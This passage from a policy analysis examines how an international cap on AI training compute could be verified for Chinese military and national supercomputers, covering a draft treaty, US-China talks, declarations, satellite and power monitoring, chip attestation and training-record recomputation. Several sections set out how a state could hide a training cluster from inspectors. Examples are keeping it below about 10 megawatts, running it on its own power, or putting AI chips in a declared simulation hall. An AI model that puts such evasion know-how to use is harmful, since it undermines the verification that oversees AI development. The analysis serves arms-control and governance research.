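Just 33 of LineShine's roughly 22,700 nodes would together be enough to exceed the hardware threshold. The 256 Tianhe processors in the largest RATrain experiment would also exceed it, since their combined speed equals that of about 17 H100s. If Tianhe's ordinary memory counts as accelerator memory, the memory limit is stricter for Tianhe, because 17 of its processors have more usable memory than 16 H100s.

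An operator could not avoid the cap by calling its machine a simulation computer, because the draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware designed for other purposes that can effectively be repurposed for AI. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that they rely on a cluster's total speed because there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. That approach suits LineShine, whose processors run both simulations and AI. But under Article V, countries are also supposed to avoid keeping AI chips beside unrelated hardware, which is impossible when the same chips run both the climate model and the language model.

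The draft would also affect NUDT as a chip designer. Article VIII restricts research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips, because such chips would make secret training easier. The treaty could therefore stop NUDT from developing a successor to the MT-3000, even if the university never trained a model.

Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers", some of which may exceed the hardware threshold without doing any AI work. Article VII(5) therefore allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. In the notes, they add that somebody must still verify that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work, and concede that treating sites differently could make the agreement look unfair.

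Article VII(3) is the hardest provision for an army to accept. It requires the operator to switch the hardware off if the technical body decides that monitoring cannot provide enough assurance. A weapons laboratory could therefore lose the computer it uses to design missiles because of a limit on AI training. An army that already refuses monitoring would be unlikely to accept that risk.

The draft's voting rules would let China or the United States avoid that outcome. Its Executive Council initially has only these two members and can act only when both agree. Either country could therefore veto the technical body's decision to switch off one of its machines, block an inspection of a suspected site on its territory, or block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. A country that suspected cheating would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on threatening to stop complying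 itself. The draft's text binds military machines more clearly than any Chinese law does, but compliance would remain close to voluntary for China and the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think it could develop if leaders came to believe that superintelligence endangered everyone, including the country that built it. That belief would give an army a reason to accept limits it would otherwise see mainly as a setback to its weapons research.

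The older treaties show that governments will sometimes limit their most important weapons when they value a rival's restraint enough. But those limits were easier to check than a compute cap would be. Rivals could count battleships in harbour and detect large underground explosions with seismometers, while no comparable instrument can detect a training run from abroad.

A fixed limit on training would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10^25 FLOP, or 53 days on LineShine, would take about six days on the same machine in two years. This is why the draft lets the technical body propose lower thresholds and also restricts research into better training methods. For slow military supercomputers, better methods could matter more than new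 processors.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The two governments are far from negotiating anything like this. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September, the White House announced the dialogue's formal name and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Public accounts of the dialogue mention no limit on military computing.

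The incident channel might not cover military bodies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told the US broadcaster VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A system built for companies would not cover an accident at a military university unless the army agreed to take part.

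Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Better testing could make commercial models safer. But a check tied to release would miss a model that an army trains for its own use and never releases, as China's 2023 measures do.

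The talks came closest to addressing military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

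These commitments concern how commanders use a model, not how much computation goes into training it. The PLA could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and still keep the promise Bessent described, as long as a person was involved in every major military operation.

Trump has said that he and Xi both want "reasonable regulations" for safety, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times story *Bessent*. The two governments discuss computing power mostly through the trade in chips. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. If the governments follow that advice, a limit on military or civilian hardware would have no obvious place in the AI talks.

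## Reporting, and what outsiders could check

A reporting requirement would restrict an army less than a cap, because the army could keep using its computers as before. But the authority that receives the reports needs other evidence to check them against. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear safeguards separate checking declarations from looking for undeclared sites. States declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors regularly check those accounts. China's national supercomputing centres have public addresses, so they are unlikely to go undeclared, though their declarations might be false. A cluster on a PLA base might never be declared.

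### What a declaration would contain

The table lists what an authority would need to know about a large computer, and what a rival could learn about China's armed forces from each entry.

| Entry | Use to the authority | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Shows where to look, and which buildings form one cluster | That a base has a large computer, and where to aim spies or missiles |
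| Operator, including everyone with administrator rights | Shows who has to obey a limit | Which unit needs such a machine, and so probably why |
| Chip type and count | Sets an upper limit on speed | How good China's own chips are, and how fast the army can simulate weapons |
| Peak speed at 16 and 8 bits | Shows how fast the machine could train a model | Little more than the chip count already gives away |
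| Power supply | Gives a figure to compare with cooling plant and grid lines | How long the site can run without the grid |
| Large training runs | Shows whether a run passed a threshold | When the army began a large AI project, and roughly how large |

The peak speed has to come with a stated precision, because an operator who could choose the precision could nearly halve the machine's reported size. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research organisation sizes AI data centres, also uses H100-equivalents but bases them on 8-bit speed. At 16 bits, LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s. Dongarra gives its peak for 8-bit integers as about 40 × 10^18 operations a second, which would make it equal to about 20,000.

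The hardware entries are less sensitive than they look. The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, as Telegraph India notes, yet Dongarra's report lists the machine's processors, its power draw of 36 megawatts and its footprint of 557 square metres. A rival can work out from these details how fast the machine is, but learns nothing about the warheads. NUDT could declare similar details for a Tianhe machine on its campus. An army would find it harder to declare a machine whose existence is secret, because the operator's name can reveal the purpose, as it would for a large computer at a centre for hypersonic aerodynamics.

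Training runs are the hardest entry to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a major AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The same claim could look normal from a national supercomputing centre.

Governments would also have to decide how large a computer must be before the duty applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, three of which set a size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts at 16 H100s, and the other two start at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. LineShine and the Sunway successor are far above all three thresholds. The 256 Tianhe chips in the RATrain experiment exceed only the lowest.

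### The TOP500 as voluntary disclosure

The TOP500 already works as a voluntary declaration, in which an operator runs a benchmark, submits the result and describes the hardware. According to Telegraph India, China stopped submitting its systems in 2023, after years of US export controls. In Global Times (2026), the analyst Ma Jihua attributes the earlier restraint to foreign sanctions and caution about disclosure. That is plausible, because the US listing of NUDT in 2015 cited the American processors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, two machines that had become famous through the ranking. A compulsory declaration would carry the same risk for China, since Washington could use a list of chips to decide which supplies to cut.

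Outsiders then had to rely on scientific papers and prize entries. These gave fairly good information about the Sunway successor, which must have at least the 98,304 chips used in the flame simulation, but they didn't show how large Tianhe-3 was.

China ended the gap in June 2026 by submitting LineShine. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the machine and wanted recognition for it. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought Beijing hoped to persuade the world that export controls are useless. If he is right, China disclosed the machine it most wanted outsiders to see, and LineShine may not be typical of the rest. LineShine kept first place in November. Tom's Hardware reported that the November list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, with AI data centres taking the new hardware.

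Dongarra's report on LineShine covers most of the hardware entries in the table, from node count to power draw, but not the processor's manufacturer. The workloads it describes are projects that scientists wanted to publicise. Global Times also lists "large-model inference" among the machine's uses, but does not name the model or the user.

A full list of users would be impractical. Global Times reports that China's national supercomputing platform, which links users to shared machines, passed a million users in January. An authority could instead ask about jobs above a certain size, such as those using a tenth of the machine for a week. On LineShine at 20 per cent utilisation, a job of that size would provide about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. As with a cap, the centre would have to add together the parts of any run split into smaller jobs.

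The ranking also doesn't show how many machines are missing from it. For the civilian centres, outsiders can at least compare it with a known total. China had approved 14 national supercomputing centres by mid-2025, according to Global Times, so an authority that received 11 declarations would know to ask about the other three. Outsiders have no such total for the PLA.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's analysts usually begin with news reports, company statements and building permits, and then study commercial satellite images. They look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which in China is often inside a plain rectangular building. Together, these features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

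The analysts also estimate power from the cooling equipment. They identify its type, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to calculate how much heat the units can remove. They then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power of the computers. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

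Epoch AI estimates that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which is impossible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

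Finding the sites is harder than measuring them. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and Epoch AI says it may miss many below 100 megawatts. An intelligence agency has better images and more analysts, but when looking for a site on a PLA base it would have no permits or company announcements to start from.

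Thermal images can show whether a known site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one of a bitcoin mine in Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows heat from cooling systems and substations. Mining, simulation and AI training all turn electricity into heat, so a thermal image does not show which of them a site is running.

### LineShine from the outside

LineShine draws about 42 megawatts at full load. Dongarra gives its footprint as 333 square metres, which probably covers little more than the cabinets. Sunway TaihuLight occupies 605 square metres but draws only 15 megawatts, so floor area is a poor guide to computing power. The cooling plant is a much better one, because it has to remove about 42 megawatts of heat from LineShine's building.

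An analyst who could see only LineShine's cooling equipment from above would estimate its power at between 30 and 59 megawatts, allowing for the usual error. Converting power into training speed requires a guess about the chips. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes an American AI data centre with 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 megawatts of computer power, or about 1,070 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, LineShine would appear to equal between 32,000 and 63,000 H100s. Its real figure at 16 bits is 11,000, so the assumption about chips causes a larger error than the power estimate does.

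The same uncertainty could help an operator hide AI chips. If a centre declared a 42-megawatt simulation machine but filled the hall with modern AI chips, it would have about 45,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, these would train a model about eight times as fast as LineShine would, and the building would look the same from space. Checking the chip type is therefore more useful than refining the power estimate, but satellites cannot identify the chips inside a building.

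LineShine is small beside the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has a capacity of about 147 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the Google site, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1.4 million H100-equivalents for xAI's Colossus 2. A search for frontier AI data centres could easily miss a machine of LineShine's size. Even if an analyst photographed it, Epoch AI's totals would leave it out, because they count only specialised AI chips and LineShine has none. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude ordinary processors from their analysis, and neither method was designed for a general-purpose machine that can also train models.

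### Grid connections

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that has no visible cooling. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre draws a high, steady load around the clock. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills do too, as presumably does a busy supercomputer running simulations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility can detect a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that the load doesn't show whether the site is used for AI. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, though it probably misses many in China.

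Foreign governments would also need Chinese grid companies to hand over the records, and the army could ask the companies not to. The army could instead generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A state able to build such reactors could run a LineShine-sized machine off the grid, though at great expense.

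### Procurement notices and scientific papers

Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, including some by military bodies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, researchers claim to have found requests for Nvidia AI chips by several institutions linked to the PLA. For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the Washington research group C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. Sellers often bury such chips in large orders with many other products.

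Fifty-six chips are enough for research or fine-tuning. Even if all were H100s in one cluster, they would need about 14 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The contracts are better evidence of who is buying than of how much they are buying, since a buyer who wants to hide a purchase need not publish a notice. The contracts would also have shown little about LineShine, because its builders used a Chinese processor that C4ADS was not looking for.

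Scientific papers can give details that no photograph shows, such as how many chips a job used and how fully it used them. Their main weakness is that a team with a secret project would publish nothing. Papers also tend to understate a machine's size, because a job may use only part of it. They do give a firm lower limit on that size, which procurement notices usually don't.

People can also provide information, as former officials did about the aerodynamics centre's supercomputer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible ways to increase confidence that no secret project exists. These sources are less useful for measuring a project's size, since a witness may know that a computer exists but not how many chips it contains.

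### Estimates of chip output

An outsider could instead add up all the chips China makes or imports, subtract those at known sites and treat the remainder as the most the army could be hiding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that US policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That implies domestic output of under 500,000 chips that year. LineShine's 11,000 H100-equivalents are equivalent to a little over 2 per cent of that.

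Smuggling makes the total much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 120 times LineShine's computing power, so subtracting known sites from the total cannot show whether the PLA has a cluster the size of LineShine.

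Ownership records narrow the search, but mostly by accounting for chips outside the army's reach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips and would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide.

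They are more optimistic about new chips, because so few companies can make the parts. For instance, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. LineShine casts some doubt on this optimism. Global Times claims that the LX2 contains China's first domestically developed memory of that kind. If a Chinese factory also made it, LineShine's builders obtained fast memory for more than 45,000 processors without using any of those three suppliers. Inspectors would then have to watch Chinese memory factories as well, and could enter them only if Beijing agreed.

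### What size of cluster would stand out

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall cooling towers, which are rare beside such a small building. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, operators can use smaller cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

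The table combines these descriptions with the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Appearance | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | A building with the chillers of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | A small building with an array of cooling towers | 29 days |
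| 100,000 | 100 to 130 | A large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is weak. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. It was not tested on any between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The most interesting military cluster would fall in that untested range, so a satellite search might well miss it. To match LineShine's training speed, an army would need 5,000 H100-equivalents of AI accelerators, which would draw perhaps 5 megawatts, or more with less efficient Chinese chips.

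Better chips will make this harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. After two years at that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts could hold more than 25,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese chips may improve more slowly because of export controls on chipmaking tools.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out larger sites, of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, if a state deliberately hides them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only in demanding conditions. A mine would be easier, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody notices the staff. A military base already has fences, guards and a reason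 to keep visitors out.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of finding a hidden site, because it depends on what intelligence agencies can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written Plan A, a scenario for a US-Chinese agreement on AI. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. The estimate assumes that both governments want the agreement and that investigators can use chip companies' customer records. It is a share of chips, so it does not give the chance of finding any particular cluster.

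The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. If smuggled chips were a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. If China's military gathered these in one cluster, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. That calculation is relevant to a race towards superintelligence but not to a cap of 10^25 FLOP, which the same cluster could exceed in ten days. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about its model of secret projects.

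Governments would have to decide how much of this uncertainty to accept. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, compares the problem to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could be used for spying. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly require declarations from large civilian sites and leave out small military ones, but the PLA would then have a good reason to keep its clusters below 10 megawatts.

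## Monitoring built into chips and data centres

Satellite images can show that a computing hall is large and busy, but not whether the machines inside are training a model. Monitoring equipment inside the hall might show this. Most proposals for such equipment are based on commercial AI chips, whose maker and user are separate companies. NUDT designs the Tianhe processors and could also be the body under inspection, so a signed statement from one of its chips would in effect be NUDT vouching for itself. Inspectors would have better reason to trust devices they had attached to the machine themselves, although most of these were still untested ideas in mid-2025.

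### What a chip can prove about itself

Attestation relies on a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. The chip signs statements with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed a statement and whether it has changed since. If an inspector sends a fresh random number and the chip includes it in the signed reply, the reply cannot be an old recording. The signed reply proves the chip's identity, so the inspector could compare the chips in a hall with a declared list.

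The chip also needs secure boot to prove anything about its work. Each time it starts, it runs its system software only after checking that an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed it. That software could record every job and sign the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, calls such records workload certificates. A certificate might state that a certain model came from a certain program and dataset. The chip could also keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that an inspector would notice if any were missing.

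A related function, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. For example, a developer supplies an encrypted model, an inspector supplies an encrypted test, and only the signed result comes out. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic.

All these functions depend on the chip's maker, because the inspector has to trust that nobody else holds a copy of the key and that the circuits enforce secure boot as described. By mid-2025 Nvidia, Google and Huawei had built or announced versions of Confidential Computing for AI chips, mainly to protect customers' data in the cloud. Convincing a rival government to trust such chips is harder. According to the RAND paper, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 flaws found in 2024 in its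 own and AMD's products of this kind.

Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but flaws in the circuits are usually permanent. In the paper's example, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Training records that an inspector can recompute

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run without repeating all of it, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) In outline, it has four steps:

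1. The developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training, and keeps the program and the data used in each interval.
2. The chips store signed fingerprints of the parameters they hold at certain moments. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the parameters, which changes if they do.
3. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, starts from the saved copy at the beginning of each, repeats the training and checks that it leads to the next saved copy.
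4. The inspector compares the saved copies with the chips' fingerprints.

If a share f of the intervals is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is:

**1 − (1 − f)^k**

If one interval in ten is false, checking 30 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. Suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal intervals. Repeating 30 of them would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform in about nine days.

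These checks show only that the declared run happened as declared. The inspector also has to account for the rest of the machine's time, when it could have done other work.

The recomputation needs a computer that the inspector trusts, and the fingerprints need trustworthy chips. Without trustworthy fingerprints the evidence is weaker, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists other tests that could partly replace them. For example, a model should have memorised the text it was trained on most recently better than older text, and the developer can prove that the initial parameters and the order of the data were random. Researchers have tested these ideas only in limited experiments. A random data order is also incompatible with reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

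Recomputation is harder when the original run used unusual processors, because chips round numbers differently and an interval repeated on another chip will not match exactly. Inspectors checking a Tianhe run could ask NUDT for some MT-3000s, but then they would be relying on NUDT's hardware again. They could also convert the program to run on their own chips and accept an approximate match. Imitating the MT-3000 in software would be far too slow for more than tiny samples. One specialist told RAND that imitating a chip this way takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

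RATrain's two test runs had almost the same loss despite different schedules, which gives some hope that approximate matching could work. But both runs used MT-3000s, and loss is a single summary figure, while an inspector would have to compare billions of parameters.

Inspectors could check many simulations the same way, by repeating the calculation between two saved states. This would help account for the time a supercomputer spends on other work. But inspectors would need the simulation's program and data, which a weapons laboratory would not willingly hand over.

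### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches the server within one millisecond of the message being sent is at most 100 kilometres away. Any delay in the equipment makes the chip seem further away than it is, so the check gives a maximum distance rather than an exact position.

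CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell NUDT's campus from the civilian supercomputing centre in Changsha, only a few kilometres away.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most developed commercial product. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that customers install on their servers. The program collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the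 H200s that Washington has licensed for China, it collects data without attestation.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States. It has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify location. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, whereas Nvidia was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024 alone.

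### The Chip Security Act and the H20 dispute

Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the Act needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, but the Act will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

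News reports disagree about what the Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from a House committee, describes location verification as compulsory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch. The reports differ because the committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether somebody has diverted a chip, but lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds, including location signals and on-site audits. The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement.

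Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an inspection provides much weaker evidence when the host can prepare for it.

The industry has been inconsistent about whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond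 to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

Chinese officials see the same functions as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden function that gives an outsider access or control. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

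A location function that the seller openly describes is not a back door, but a Chinese buyer would struggle to confirm that it did nothing else. American inspectors would have the same difficulty confirming what an NUDT chip does. Each government has reason to distrust security functions that the other side designed.

The dispute does not extend to Chinese military chips. The Chip Security Act covers certain chips exported from the United States or moved between or within foreign countries. The United States exported none of the processors in the newest Tianhe and Sunway machines or in LineShine. The Chinese regulator issued its summons to protect Chinese users from a foreign supplier, so it did not require NUDT to reveal anything.

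### Limits on links between chips

A government could also limit how many chips can work together. Sastry and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips communicate at full speed only within an authorised group. This limits the size of a cluster without anyone examining its work. The inspector has to trust the chip or the network hardware that enforces the limit, and there is no proven version for large AI clusters.

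Limiting the number of nodes that fast links can join is a poor fit for supercomputers, whose simulations need those links as much as AI training does. Just 33 LineShine nodes would exceed the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Keeping every group below that size would split the machine into about 700 pieces. One weather forecasting system in Dongarra's report runs on 20,000 nodes at once and could not run on any of them. NUDT designs both the processor and the network for Tianhe machines, so there would be no independent component to enforce the limit.

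### Who would vouch for the three processors

The table shows how little outsiders know about the security of the three processors. The last row gives the number of chips an operator would have to replace if the functions were missing.

| | MT-3000 (Tianhe) | SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | LX2 (LineShine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | NUDT | Probably the designers of the earlier Sunway chip, who have reported military ties | Unconfirmed; a market research firm points to Huawei |
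| Manufacturer | Not publicly confirmed | Not publicly confirmed | Not stated |
| Security functions | None in Lu and colleagues' description of its architecture | Unknown | None in Dongarra's report |
| Chips to replace | About 62,000 in a machine with a 64-bit peak of 10^18 FLOP/s | At least 98,304 | About 45,000 |

The functions may be present despite the gaps. Lu and colleagues were writing about speed, so they describe the MT-3000's cores, memories and internal connections. The LX2 is the chip most likely to have the functions, because it uses Armv9, the current generation of Arm's architecture, which offers Confidential Computing as an option. It is unknown whether the LX2's designers included it. If Huawei designed the chip, it could draw on its own work on Confidential Computing.

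Software alone cannot add these functions to a finished chip that lacks the necessary circuits. The first program a chip runs is normally fixed in its circuits at the factory, and the private key needs protected storage. If a chip already has secure boot but lets the operator turn it off, an update might make secure boot permanent. Engineers could also add a separate security chip to each circuit board to sign a record of the software the computer loads. But the processor would still have to supply that record, so the inspector would still be trusting the processor's designer.

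Foreign inspectors might trust NUDT's chips after taking some apart, and the appendices to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describe how this could work. NUDT would disclose the design of at least the security circuits. Inspectors would choose finished chips at random, remove their layers one by one, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the disclosed design. They would also have to confirm that the design itself had no back doors, and the two sides would need a way to create keys that NUDT could not copy.

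The formula for checking training records also gives the number of chips inspectors would have to destroy. If 1 per cent of the processors had been altered, inspectors would need to take apart about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. A machine with 62,000 processors could spare that many. The larger obstacle is that NUDT would be showing a rival government part of the design of its best supercomputer chip. Inspectors would also have to sample every later batch of replacement chips.

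Inspectors also have reason to distrust the chip's stated speed, which they need to estimate how much training it could do. Published figures for the MT-3000 can differ by a factor of two, depending on how operations are counted. Inspectors could settle this by running a known program on the chip and timing it.

### Recorders and meters outside the chip

Devices outside the chip avoid the worst of this problem because they do not require NUDT to have built anything into its processors. The two governments could agree on a simple design, publish it and watch the devices being made. They could also add the devices to existing machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two main kinds, network recorders and power sensors.

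A network recorder copies some of the data passing between parts of a computer. If the operator declares a computing job, inspectors can check whether the recorded traffic fits it. Recorders close to the chips would capture the most, but on commercial AI servers the fastest links are proprietary and often inside the same package as the chips. According to the paper, links between servers are therefore easier to record, although they reveal less of the work.

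Large training runs have to use those outer links. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 80 gigabytes of usable memory on an MT-3000 can hold the values needed to train about 5 billion parameters, so a larger model would normally be spread across several chips. A LineShine node has 576 gigabytes and could hold about 36 billion. A smaller model would still produce regular traffic if many nodes trained copies of it, because the nodes have to combine their corrections.

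LineShine would produce far too much network traffic to store. According to Dongarra, each node can send 1.6 trillion bits a second through eight network ports, which would fill a one-terabyte disk in five seconds. Even if recorders kept only one part in 10,000, the recordings from all the nodes could total about 39 petabytes a day at full speed. That would fill a 200-petabyte storage system, the low end of the range planned for LineShine, in five days. Recorders would have to keep much smaller samples or analyse the data on the spot. Traffic on a Tianhe machine would be easier to record if it moved between chips at the 3.7 gigabytes a second that the RATrain team measured between clusters. At that rate, a one-terabyte disk would last about four and a half minutes.

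Inspectors must also be able to read the traffic, so the operator has to leave it unencrypted or give a trusted device the decryption key. Working out from the recordings exactly which program ran was still an unsolved problem in 2025.

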